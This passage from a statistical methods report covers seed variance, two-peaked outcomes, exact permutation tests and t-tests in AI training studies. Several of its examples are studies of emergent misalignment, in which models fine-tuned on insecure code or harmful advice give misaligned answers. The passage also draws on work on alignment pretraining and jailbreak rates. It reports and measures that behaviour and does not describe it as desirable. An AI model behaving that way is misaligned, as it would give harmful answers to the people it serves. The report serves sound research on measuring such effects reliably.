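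For emergent misalignment, seeds can affect whether a study reports the effect at all. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a post by two of the researchers who named the phenomenon, warns that its strength differs between models fine-tuned identically except for the seed, and recommends training at least a couple of models per setup. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, did this for 12 open models. With each of two seeds they fine-tuned every model on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. They then had another model rate the alignment of its answers from 0 to 10. The effect is the drop in rating relative to the control. Five models had a significant effect with at least one seed (asterisks mark p < 0.05):

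| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent when it is significant with both seeds, which is true of only 2 of the 12 models. That count depends heavily on the significance threshold. The first seed of Llama-3.1-70B gave an effect of 0.99 and missed the threshold, while the first seed of Qwen3-235B gave 1.02 and met it. All five models moved in the same direction with both seeds, so the table is better evidence that the effect varies in size than that it appears with some seeds and not others. The gaps between seeds imply an SD of roughly 0.7 points for these five models (a calculation added here), which is large compared with most of the effects.

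Two seeds are also too few to estimate reliably how often an effect occurs. A model that became misaligned in half of all runs would have a one-in-four chance of showing no misalignment with either seed, and would then look immune. The result was much clearer for training on reckless medical advice, which produced significant misalignment in all 12 models, though the test questions about safety and harm overlap with that training data.

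Some effects are too unreliable to study with a handful of runs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) initially planned to use subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a preference from data generated by a teacher model. The paper dropped this setup because fewer than 20% of the runs, across five models with five seeds each, raised the preference by more than 5% over the baseline. Its other experiments excluded any run in which the initial fine-tuning failed to produce misalignment. This makes sense for a study of what later training does to an already misaligned model, but it means the results describe only the runs where the initial fine-tuning worked.

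### Two-peaked outcomes

A seed SD is a good summary when runs scatter evenly around an average. Sometimes they fall into two clusters, because some runs acquire an ability or a habit and others don't. Of the 59 RoBERTa-large fine-tunes described earlier, most scored near 0.97 and several scored near chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their low score was also an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation, but three runs are too few to tell.

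In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds per model size, enough to see the clusters. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. A researcher who trained one model per size could mistake this gradual change in probability for a sudden new ability.

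The same thing happened with a language model. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. These were not complete pretraining runs, so their results may vary more or less than those of models pretrained from scratch.

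The clusters also appeared in the models' loss on MMLU answers, which is continuous, so they did not come from the pass-or-fail scoring of accuracy. The training loss of the 80 runs, however, had a single smooth peak. Someone who looked only at training loss would have had no reason to suspect that the runs fell into distinct groups.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar split in the ten-seed Pythia models whose average accuracy was stable. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, some seeds of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at 160 million and 410 million weights. The seeds that succeeded did so at different points in training. The ability appeared abruptly, when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to draw on. When the researchers inserted these learned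 attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint, most of the ability appeared there too. Two runs can therefore differ at a given training step simply because only one has learned the patterns so far.

To see why a mean and an SD mislead here, suppose that a share p of runs ends near a high score H and the rest near a low score L, with a small SD s inside each cluster. Then

mean = pH + (1 − p)L

variance = s² + p(1 − p)(H − L)²

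A hypothetical recipe gives 2% misaligned answers in four runs out of five and 42% in the fifth, with s equal to 1 point. The mean is 10% and the SD is 16 points, but no run scores near 10%.

A small sample makes this worse. Three baseline runs all land in the low cluster 51% of the time, and the researcher then estimates a seed SD of about 1 point. If the researcher tests an intervention that has no effect with a single run, and that run lands in the high cluster, the intervention appears to raise misalignment by 40 points, or 40 estimated SDs. About one time in ten, all three baseline runs land in the low cluster and the intervention run lands in the high one, and the researcher would report overwhelming evidence of harm.

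It is better to report every run's score and, where clusters are visible, the share of runs in each. That share may also be what matters for safety. An intervention that cut the share of runs in the bad cluster from 20% to 5% would be valuable, but detecting that change with 80% power would take about 75 runs per arm.

### Do stable capability scores excuse single-run alignment studies?

Researchers who train one model per arm sometimes defend this choice by citing evidence that training is stable across seeds. *SPICE* cites related work in which the standard deviation of the loss was at most 0.011 over four seeds, and it reports its own losses to two decimal places. Tice and colleagues cite stable training dynamics in their study of misalignment.

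The argument is reasonable for *SPICE*, because that paper compares methods by their loss. But it applies a figure from models with 134 million weights to models with up to 551 million, trained with a different method. With an SD of 0.011, single runs of two equally good methods would often differ by 0.01 or 0.02, so gaps in the second decimal place are weak evidence that one method is better, while larger gaps are fairly reliable.

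Large effects also make single runs more defensible in safety research. *DACE* (2026), which describes a method for training a model against an evolving attacker, repeated its main comparison with three seeds on one 7-billion-parameter model. The main safety margins were 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds. The paper treats smaller differences between the two methods, in compliance with harmless requests and in instruction following, as noise. It used single runs for its two other models, which is a modest risk with margins that large. But the team knew the margins were large relative to the spread only because it had measured that spread on the outcome it cared about.

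The argument is much weaker when the evidence of stability concerns one outcome and the claim concerns another. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training loss was smoothly distributed across runs, but behaviour fell into two clusters. The Pythia models had stable average accuracy, yet agreed only moderately on individual answers and differed in whether they learned particular skills. A plausible reason is that training pushes every run towards low loss on the training text, but many different models can achieve nearly the same loss without behaving alike in situations the text doesn't cover, which alignment studies often test.

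How much identical training runs differ depends on the specific outcome, not just on whether it measures capability or safety. The fine-tuned Greek models varied in accuracy but hardly at all in the language they reasoned in. The seed SD therefore has to come from the outcome under test, or at least from a similar one.

Alignment pretraining shows how much this matters. Each effect that Tice and colleagues found on their article questions rests on two single runs. If runs scatter normally, a gap between two single runs reaches the 5% level only when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8 seed SDs. Each effect therefore passes only if σ is below a certain value:

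| Change to the pretraining data | Effect on misalignment | Passes if the seed SD is below |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about aligned AI added | 36-point fall | 13 points |
| AI discussion filtered out | 14-point fall | 5 points |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 6-point rise | 2.2 points |

Nobody has measured σ for these questions. The nearest figure is the 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues found for jailbreaks. With that σ, the two larger effects would be distinguishable from chance, but the smallest would not. The figure is only a rough guide, since their models were smaller, had been through post-training and faced a different kind of test. The 36-point effect would still be distinguishable from chance if the true σ were three times as large, but the 14-point effect would not be if it were 1.5 times as large.

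The repeated pretraining runs reach only 7 billion weights, so it is also uncertain how much larger models vary between seeds. Zhao and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired skills more reliably, which suggests that some seed variance shrinks with scale. But both outliers in *PolyPythias* were at its largest size, and a model with 671 billion weights showed both the strongest emergent misalignment from insecure code and the widest gap between seeds.

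## Exact tests with few runs and their smallest possible p-value

Exact tests don't require an estimate of the seed SD, σ, so researchers can use them when they have no trustworthy figure for it. These tests rank the observed result among other results that would have been equally likely if the intervention did nothing. They don't assume that runs are normally distributed, and they keep the false positive rate at or below the stated rate with any number of runs, even when the distribution of outcomes has two peaks. But the number of runs sets a lower limit on the p-value, no matter how large the effect is.

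A permutation test ranks the observed result against the results obtained by reassigning the arm labels among existing runs. This requires no new training, but there are only a few ways to relabel a few runs. A Monte Carlo test ranks the observed result against fresh draws generated under the null hypothesis. In many fields a computer can easily simulate thousands of such draws, but in a training study each draw is another baseline model and requires a full training run.

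### Three runs against three

In the invented data filter example, three baseline models gave misaligned answers 18%, 21% and 24% of the time, and one filtered model did so 12% of the time. Suppose the lab now trains two more filtered models, which give misaligned answers 15% and 19% of the time. The average is 21.0% for the baseline models and 15.3% for the filtered models, a drop of 5.7 percentage points.

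If the filter does nothing and the runs are exchangeable, every set of three scores from these six was equally likely to be labeled "filtered". There are C(6, 3) = 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 such sets. The six runs have 720 orderings, but reordering runs within an arm doesn't change which runs are labeled "filtered". *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) gives a smaller example with one treated subject and two controls, where the six orderings count each of the three possible assignments twice.

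Each row below holds two of the 20 splits, because swapping the labels reverses the sign of the difference.

| Labelled filtered | Labelled baseline | Drop (points) | Drop with labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 15, 18 | 19, 21, 24 | 6.3 | −6.3 |
| **12, 15, 19** | **18, 21, 24** | **5.7 (observed)** | −5.7 |
| 12, 15, 21 | 18, 19, 24 | 4.3 | −4.3 |
| 12, 18, 19 | 15, 21, 24 | 3.7 | −3.7 |
| 12, 15, 24 | 18, 19, 21 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
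| 12, 18, 21 | 15, 19, 24 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| 12, 19, 21 | 15, 18, 24 | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| 12, 18, 24 | 15, 19, 21 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 12, 19, 24 | 15, 18, 21 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 12, 21, 24 | 15, 18, 19 | −1.7 | 1.7 |

The p-value is the share of splits that do at least as well as the real one:

p = (number of splits with a drop at least as large as the observed drop) / (number of splits)

Two of the 20 splits show a drop of at least 5.7 points, so the one-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. A two-sided test also counts equally large rises, which brings the total to four splits and the p-value to 0.20. The test is guaranteed to limit false positives because, under the null hypothesis, the observed split is a random pick from the 20, so the chance that it is among the k most extreme is k/20.

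If the last filtered model had scored 17% instead of 19%, every filtered run would have scored lower than every baseline. No other split of the six runs would have matched the observed drop, so the one-sided p-value would have been 1/20, or 0.05. It would still have been 0.05 if the three filtered models had never misbehaved.

### How low the p-value can go

The smallest attainable p-value, or floor, of a one-sided test is one divided by the number of equally likely labellings:

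- n intervention runs against m baseline runs: 1/C(n + m, n)
- one intervention run against m baseline runs: 1/(m + 1)
- n pairs, each with one run from either arm: 1/2ⁿ

With equal arms or pairs, a two-sided test doubles these minimum p-values, because swapping every label always gives a result exactly as extreme as the observed one. With unequal arms, the labels can't be swapped this way, so a test that ranks labellings by absolute difference can reach the one-sided minimum. Doubling the one-sided p-value is still the usual convention because it guarantees that each direction gets at most half of the false positives.

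| Design | Training runs | Labellings | One-sided floor | Two-sided floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 against 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 against 3 | 6 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 against 5 | 7 | 21 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 4 against 4 | 8 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 10 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 1 against 19 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 against 39 | 40 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
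| 3 pairs | 6 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 pairs | 10 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs | 12 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 pairs | 16 | 256 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With a single intervention run, an exact one-sided test needs 19 baseline runs to reach p = 0.05, but with three intervention runs it needs only three. Comparing one run against 19 baselines therefore makes sense mainly when the baselines already exist. If the 25 BERT models of Sellam and colleagues were the baselines, the smallest possible p-value for one new run would be 1/26, or 0.038. With the ten Pythia models at each size, it would be 1/11, or 0.09. The new run would have to use the same training setup as the old ones.

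One-sided tests are attractive with so few runs, but researchers must choose the direction before they know the results, and they can't detect an effect in the other direction. This limitation matters in alignment work. In OpenAI's midtraining comparison, one benchmark came out opposite to the expected direction, and a one-sided test would not have counted that result as evidence of an effect.

A lab with many small comparisons can lower the smallest possible p-value by pooling them. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) describes a method that tests each comparison's result against the relabelled results of all the comparisons. Ten comparisons of three runs against three would provide 200 relabelled differences, so a p-value could fall as low as 0.005. The guarantee then holds on average over the ten comparisons, not for each one. An outcome much noisier than the others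 can look significant just because the method compares it with less noisy ones.

Runs can be labelled in many more ways when the arms form an ordered series of doses. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), a study of image models for skin lesions, enumerates all 72,072 ways to assign runs to three ordered groups of 5, 5 and 3.

### Pairs and sign flips

When runs come in pairs, for example because both arms use the same seeds, the labels can only be swapped within a pair. Swapping them turns a difference of +3 points into −3. If the intervention does nothing, both signs were equally likely, so the test lists all 2ⁿ sign patterns for the n pairs and counts how many give an average difference at least as large as the observed one.

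*Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) used this test to compare two methods of transferring a model's internal state across five language models trained with different seeds. One method had lower error on three models and higher error on two. Of the 32 sign patterns, 24 gave an average difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.75.

A sign-flip test uses the size of each difference, whereas the simpler sign test only counts how many differences are positive, so the two can give very different p-values. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (Vaidya, Vinod and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimisers (rules for updating a model's weights) on eight shared seeds, and the new optimiser had the lower loss on six. A two-sided sign test on six out of eight gives p = 0.29. The paper's paired permutation test gave 0.031, or 8 of 256 sign patterns, which is possible only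 if the new optimiser was worse by small margins on the other two seeds.

The two tests have the same smallest possible p-value. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) points out that a two-sided sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three seeds or below 0.0156 with seven. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment with 16 pairs of runs, which lowers the two-sided minimum to 0.00003.

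### Counting the observed result among the draws

One intervention run against m baselines can be seen as a permutation test with m + 1 labellings or as a Monte Carlo test with m draws. Both give

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

where b is the number of baselines at least as extreme as the intervention run. The two added ones stand for the intervention run itself, which belongs among the results it is ranked with.

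Using b/m, the share of baselines at least as extreme as the intervention run, understates the p-value by about 1/m and often raises the rate of false positives. With three baselines and an intervention run that beats them all, b/m is zero, even though the intervention run has a one-in-four chance of coming first under the null hypothesis. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, found this mistake in many published algorithms and software tools.

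An error of 1/m hardly matters for a single test with 10,000 relabellings, but it matters a lot when the draws are training runs. Suppose one of 20 baselines beats the intervention run. Then b/m is 0.05, which looks significant, but the correct p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. A lab that used b/m with 20 baselines would get false positives almost twice as often as it intended.

*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) traces the add-one rule to a 1957 paper by Dwass and notes that the rule is valid for any number of draws. Three baselines therefore give a valid p-value, but it can't be lower than 0.25.

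Software that relabels runs at random can obscure the smallest possible p-value. With 9,999 random relabellings of six runs, three per group, about one in twenty reproduces the observed split, so the p-value is near 0.05 even when the groups separate perfectly. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves that the add-one formula is exact when the relabellings all differ from one another and from the observed one. With only 20 splits, it is simpler to list them all.

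Ties also raise the p-value. The usual rule counts a split that ties with the observed result as equally extreme, and *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes that this makes the test conservative. In the data-filter example, suppose the last filtered model had scored 18%, the same as the best baseline. Swapping these two runs gives another split with the same drop, so p doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

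Ties are common in safety tests because many models never show the behaviour. Suppose three baseline runs and two of three intervention runs score 0%, and the third intervention run scores 40%. There are 20 ways to split the six runs into two arms of three, and the high score falls in the intervention arm in half of them, so p = 0.5. This is sensible for an outcome whose distribution has two peaks, because one bad run could have turned up in either arm.

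### What few runs cost in power

An exact test can give a significant result if its smallest possible p-value is below 0.05, but it may still be unlikely to do so. Barnard proposed Monte Carlo tests in 1963, and Hope (1968) and Marriott (1979) studied how much power they lose when there are few draws. The power figures in this section were calculated for this report, using a one-sided test at 0.05 and assuming that run results are normally distributed with the same seed SD in both arms.

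Using fewer baselines reduces power only a little until the smallest possible p-value exceeds the significance threshold, when power drops to zero. If the baseline distribution were known exactly, a single intervention run would have 80% power to detect an effect of 2.5 seed SDs at a threshold of 0.05. With 99 baselines, the power for the same effect is about 78%, and with 19 it is about 72%. With 18 it is zero, because the p-value can't go below 1/19, or about 0.053.

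The main limit on power is having only one intervention run. With one intervention run and 19 baselines, the effect has to be about 2.8 seed SDs for 80% power. With three of each, it has to be only about 2.6 seed SDs, and the test takes 6 training runs instead of 20. Both designs have the same smallest possible p-value, but averaging over three intervention runs (or requiring all three to beat the baselines) makes the result depend much less on the luck of a single run.

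A two-sided test at 0.05 with four runs per arm also requires complete separation, because the second-smallest possible p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. The minimum detectable effect is about 2.9 seed SDs, which would be about 10 points if the seed SD were 3.44 points, as Chang and colleagues found for jailbreaks.

In theory, a test can use randomness to reach significance at the 5% level even when its smallest possible p-value is higher. *Cheap Permutation Testing* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2025) defines its tests so that a result exactly on the boundary is significant with a probability chosen to make the false-positive rate exactly 5%. For a two-sided test with three runs per arm, this would mean tossing a coin to decide significance whenever the arms separate completely. This is mathematically valid, but few readers would accept a safety claim that depended on a coin toss.

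### Floors in published studies

In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had three runs per arm, and their results reached the smallest p-value an exact test can give with that few runs. They fine-tuned a small model to repair faulty computer programs, and their intervention also trained it to give low probability to wrong code visible in its input. After one round of repair, the three intervention runs fixed 18.3%, 18.9% and 19.4% of programs, and all three baseline runs fixed 13.9%. The two arms did not overlap on this measure or on three others, with gaps of 7 to 12 times the pooled seed SD.

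A two-sided exact test based on ranks (the Mann–Whitney test) gave a p-value of 0.10 on all four measures. Zhang and colleagues correctly explain that 0.10 is the lowest value the test can return with these six models and is not a null result. The four p-values are not independent evidence, since they come from the same models. Welch's t-test, which assumes normally distributed data and has no such minimum, gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008.

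Here the exact test's p-value is a poor summary of the evidence because it doesn't reflect how far apart the arms are. It would also have been 0.10 if the worst intervention run had beaten the best baseline run by a hundredth of a point. Reporting the six scores lets readers see the size of the gap.

A study planned without checking the smallest possible p-value can set a criterion that no result could meet. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) tested whether a language model that cleans up decompiled code relies on certain parts of its input. The preregistered plan required p < 0.05 from a two-sided signed-rank test on five pairs, but the smallest p-value that test can give is 0.0625. The pairs were code functions, not training runs, but the arithmetic is the same. Asjad called this "a defect in our pre-registration" and extended the study, first to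 12 functions and then to the full sets of 25 and 20.

The extension also showed that the floor had been a useful warning. With five textbook functions, one part of the input appeared to improve the model's variable names by 0.060 on a similarity scale, and the 95% resampling interval (0.007 to 0.132) excluded zero. The estimated effect was 0.054 with 12 functions, where the test gave p = 0.021, but −0.005 with all 25. A resampling interval has no such floor, and with five units it can be much too narrow.

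At least part of a null sample for emergent misalignment may already exist. Domingues and colleagues report that the matched controls for twelve of their harmful datasets showed almost no rise in misalignment. A researcher could test a suspicious new dataset by fine-tuning one of their models on it and ranking the result among that model's twelve controls. The smallest possible p-value would be 1/13, or about 0.077.

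Pooling the controls of all eight models to lower this floor would be wrong because the models differ greatly in how strongly they react to fine-tuning. On harmful data, the average shift ranged from almost nothing to more than half the maximum, so a fine-tune of a sensitive model is not exchangeable with a control from a resistant one. Averaging each dataset's result over the eight models is valid, but it leaves twelve control datasets and the same floor. The new dataset must also resemble the controls in everything except possible harm. If its topic is unusual or its answers are much longer, it could rank first for that reason alone.

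Each harmful fine-tune was built to match one control, so the null hypothesis allows swapping labels only within a pair, not across the whole set. With the dataset as the unit of analysis, twelve pairs per model give 4,096 sign patterns, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.0002. Training randomness can still cause a difference within a pair even though both runs use the same seed, because the runs train on different answers from the first step and a small disturbance is enough to make them diverge. Domingues and colleagues argue that it cannot, which is too strong.

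### What breaks exchangeability

Exchangeability fails whenever the arms differ in anything besides the intervention. Zhang and colleagues report this problem in another comparison in the same paper, which tested whether the model should also be trained on correct code that it can see. One arm ran on four H200 chips and the other on four A100 chips with a newer version of a software library, and each arm had a single run. Twenty runs per arm on the same two setups would have produced a tiny p-value for any consistent difference, but would not have shown whether the training method or the machines caused it.

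Their three-seed comparison was better balanced. Each arm had one run on four chips and two on two chips, so an effect of chip count that is the same in both arms adds to the spread but not to the difference between the arms. A strict test would swap labels only among runs with the same number of chips, which leaves 2 × 6 = 12 labellings and raises the smallest possible one-sided p-value from 0.05 to 0.083. Since both arms used the same three seeds, an even stricter test would swap labels only within seeds, which leaves 8 labellings and a smallest possible p-value of 0.125. The choice hardly affects the conclusion here, because the four-chip runs differed from the average of the two-chip runs by at most 0.15 points, while the arms differed by 4 to 5 points.

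A lab can create exchangeability through random assignment. If it has six training slots on different machines and dates, it can choose at random which three will train the filtered models. This random choice makes all 20 possible splits equally likely under the null hypothesis, even if the machines differ. The method only works for future runs. A lab that reuses old baselines, as Tice and colleagues did for their pretraining, has to argue that nothing relevant has changed since those runs.

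Unequal tuning is harder to spot. Suppose a team trains k intervention models and compares only the best with m baselines. If the intervention does nothing, the best of the k beats every baseline with probability k/(k + m). With 3 tries and 19 baselines, this is 3/22, or 14%, while the reported p-value would be 0.05. Trying several learning rates for the new method and only one for the baseline raises the false positive rate in the same way, and it can also make the new method better for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Extra seeds do not correct this second problem and make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

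Vaidya and colleagues tried three learning rates for every method on two tuning seeds, picked the best rate for each method, and then ran eight new seeds for the comparison. Tuning every method equally kept the comparison fair, and using new seeds ensured that a lucky tuning run did not count as evidence.

### "No effect on any run" and "equal averages"

*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a strong null hypothesis, under which two groups have identical distributions, from a weak one, under which only some summary such as the average is equal. In a training study, the strong null means that the intervention has no effect on any run. Permutation tests are exact for the strong null, but they can give too many false positives for the weak one, because an intervention can change the spread of outcomes without changing the average.

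Mao and colleagues trained a model with random rewards on prompts made of random text, 32 times with a mathematics instruction in the prompt and 32 times without it. The model started at 20.5% accuracy on real problems. Without the instruction, every measured accuracy was between 14.5% and 23%. With it, some runs ended far higher, and the best reached 68.5%. The instruction clearly affected the outcome, but a change in the average would not fully describe its effect.

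The mathematics shows when this matters. Write σ₁ for the seed SD of the n intervention runs and σ₀ for that of the m baselines. The true variance of the difference between the averages is

σ₁²/n + σ₀²/m

but relabelling mixes the two arms, and in large samples the permutation test behaves as if the variance were

σ₁²/m + σ₀²/n

This rearranges DiCiccio and colleagues' formulas. The two agree when the arms have the same size or the same spread. They differ most when the intervention arm is small and more variable than the other arm.

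Suppose an intervention leaves the average unchanged but triples the seed SD. With one intervention run and 19 baselines, the intervention run ranks first about 27% of the time instead of 5%. With three runs in each arm, complete separation in the expected direction happens about 7% of the time, much closer to the intended 5%. Splitting the runs equally between arms therefore makes this error less likely, and it also gives a lower minimum p-value for the same number of runs.

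A significant result in the first design would justify rejecting "no effect on any run", but not concluding that the intervention raises the average. For a safety intervention, a wider spread may matter in itself, because it means some models turn out much worse than any baseline.

DiCiccio and colleagues recommend dividing the difference by its estimated standard error before relabelling, which makes the test of equal averages valid in large samples. With three runs per arm, the standard error is a rough estimate, so the correction is unreliable. With one intervention run, the standard error can't be computed because spread can't be estimated from a single score.

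## Estimating the spread from few seeds and testing with it

A t-test measures the gap between arms in seed SDs, so unlike an exact test, it can give a very small p-value with few runs if the gap is large enough. But the researcher has to estimate the seed SD, σ, from those same runs and assume that outcomes are normally distributed. Three or five runs give a poor estimate of σ and are too few to check that assumption.

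### How closely a few runs fix the seed SD

Suppose m baseline runs have scores x₁ to xₘ with average x̄. The usual estimate of the seed variance is

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (m − 1)

For normal outcomes, (m − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. (Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information about the spread. One of the m goes to estimating the average.) With three runs, this quantity lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of cases, and solving for σ gives a 95% interval:

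s × √(2/7.38) ≤ σ ≤ s × √(2/0.0506)

The true seed SD could therefore be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. Five runs narrow this to 0.60 to 2.9 times, and ten runs to 0.69 to 1.8 times.

The interval stretches further upwards because a few runs can easily land close together by chance. With three runs, s is below σ 63% of the time and below half of σ 22% of the time. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026), a study of how the seed affects speech recognition for different demographic groups, corrects for the average shortfall by dividing s by a constant (0.886 for three runs, 0.952 for six). This makes the estimate right on average but no more precise.

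Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three seeds, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. From the 4.4-point estimate, they calculated that they needed 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect. The same formula gives 3 seeds per arm at the low end of the interval and about 400 at the high end. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, the seed variance appeared to be near zero when estimated from three seeds, but the full set of 44 showed that it was larger.

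### The t-test

Take one new run and m baselines. If the intervention does nothing, the new score has variance σ² and the baseline average has variance σ²/m, so their difference has variance σ²(1 + 1/m). Putting s in place of σ gives

t = (x_new − x̄) / (s × √(1 + 1/m))

If σ were known, a ratio beyond ±1.96 would be significant at the 5% level. Since s may be much too small, the test compares t with the wider t distribution on m − 1 degrees of freedom. The gap then has to exceed

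t* × s × √(1 + 1/m)

where t* is the two-sided 5% cut-off of that distribution.

| Baseline runs | t* | Gap needed, in estimated seed SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.1 |

A third baseline is worth a great deal, and an eleventh is worth little, since the luck of the single new run remains.

In the invented data-filter example, the three baselines average 21%, with a standard deviation s of 3 points. Significance at the 5% level requires a gap of 14.9 points, so the filtered model would have had to score about 6% or lower. It scored 12%, which gives t = −2.6 and a two-sided p-value of 0.12.

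With n intervention runs and m baselines, the usual version combines the spread within the two arms,

s_p² = ((n − 1)s₁² + (m − 1)s₀²) / (n + m − 2)

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / (s_p × √(1/n + 1/m))

and has n + m − 2 degrees of freedom. The averages have to differ by 2.3 pooled SDs with three runs per arm and by 1.5 with five. With one run per arm there are zero degrees of freedom and no test.

### What the normality assumption buys

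Suppose the three filtered models score 12%, 15% and 17%, all below the three baselines. The t-test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.049, while the exact test on the same six numbers cannot give one below 0.10. The t-test's p-value is lower only because the test assumes that scores follow a normal curve, which determines how rarely runs land far from their average. Six runs are too few to check that assumption.

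In *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) studied federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. They repeated each comparison over five random divisions of the data. They chose a paired t-test, which assumes normally distributed differences, because the standard rank-based test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs. In their strongest comparison, a model pretrained on medical text beat a simple baseline in all five pairs, and the t-test gave p = 0.004 (0.037 after correcting for ten comparisons). The exact p-value would be 0.0625, so the normality assumption makes the uncorrected p-value about 15 times smaller. Relying on that assumption is reasonable when the gap is large and consistent, as it is here, but less so when the gap is marginal. The researchers base their conclusions on the pattern across comparisons,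 six of which have intervals that include zero.

An outlier can spoil the test in either direction. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. As baselines, they make s so large that a new run would need a score below 52 or above 95.6 to count as different. Now suppose the two high runs had been the baselines and the low one the "intervention". The baselines differ by only 0.2 points, so t is 44 and p is 0.015, although nothing changed except the seed. (This picks out the odd run after the fact, so it shows how the error happens and not how often.)

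The t-test's false positive rate depends on the shape of the distribution. In the hypothetical two-peaked recipe from earlier, one run in five gives about 42% misaligned answers and the rest give about 2%. With three baselines and one run of a useless intervention, the false positive rate is about 13% instead of 5%. With ten baselines it is still about 8%. With three runs in each arm, it falls to about 2%, because one high run inflates the pooled SD and hides any difference. Equal arms are the safer design here too, but they have little power when the outcome is two-peaked like this.

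An alternative for such outcomes is the failure-rate claim that Choi and colleagues define, which states that a run of a recipe misses a required score with probability at most ε. If all m runs pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

This is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten, and just under 5% for 59. The calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and the high numbers reflect how little we can learn about rare bad runs from three good ones.

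### Borrowing variance from other runs and outcomes

When a team can't do more training runs, it can get information about σ from another setting. This always assumes that σ is similar in both settings.

The mildest form is the pooled SD above, which assumes that both arms vary equally. *Nanopath* (2026), a project on models for microscope images of tissue, trained two recipes with three seeds each. It pooled their seed SDs, 0.0023 and 0.0004, into 0.0017 to help set a fixed threshold of 0.004 for a reliable improvement. If the separate SDs are accurate, two identical runs of the first recipe would differ by more than 0.004 about 23% of the time and two runs of the second almost never would, so the threshold would be too lax for the first recipe and far too strict for the second. But three runs per arm are too few to establish that the SDs differ. The first recipe's variance is 28 times the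 second's, yet the standard test for equal variances gives p = 0.07.

Interventions can also make training less consistent across seeds. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) had four arms with three seeds each. In the arm trained to give short, hedged answers, the three seeds moved the score by −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points. The number of questions answered varied by 344 across those seeds, against at most 72 in any other arm. Pooling the spread across all four arms would have made this arm's result look much more precise than it was.

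Welch's t-test doesn't assume equal variances in the two arms. It uses s₁²/n + s₀²/m for the variance of the difference, which leaves fewer effective degrees of freedom. For the *Nanopath* recipes they fall from 4 to about 2.1, and the gap needed rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 4. Welch's test is usually still worth using when an intervention might change the spread, but it requires at least two runs in each arm.

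A second form borrows across outcomes. Smyth (2004) developed the standard method for gene-expression studies, which measure thousands of genes in a handful of samples. It shrinks each outcome's variance towards a typical value:

s̃² = (d₀s₀² + d × s²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s₀² is the typical variance over all outcomes and d is the degrees of freedom for this outcome. The weight d₀ is estimated from the data and is large when the outcomes have similar variances. The t-test then has d₀ + d degrees of freedom.

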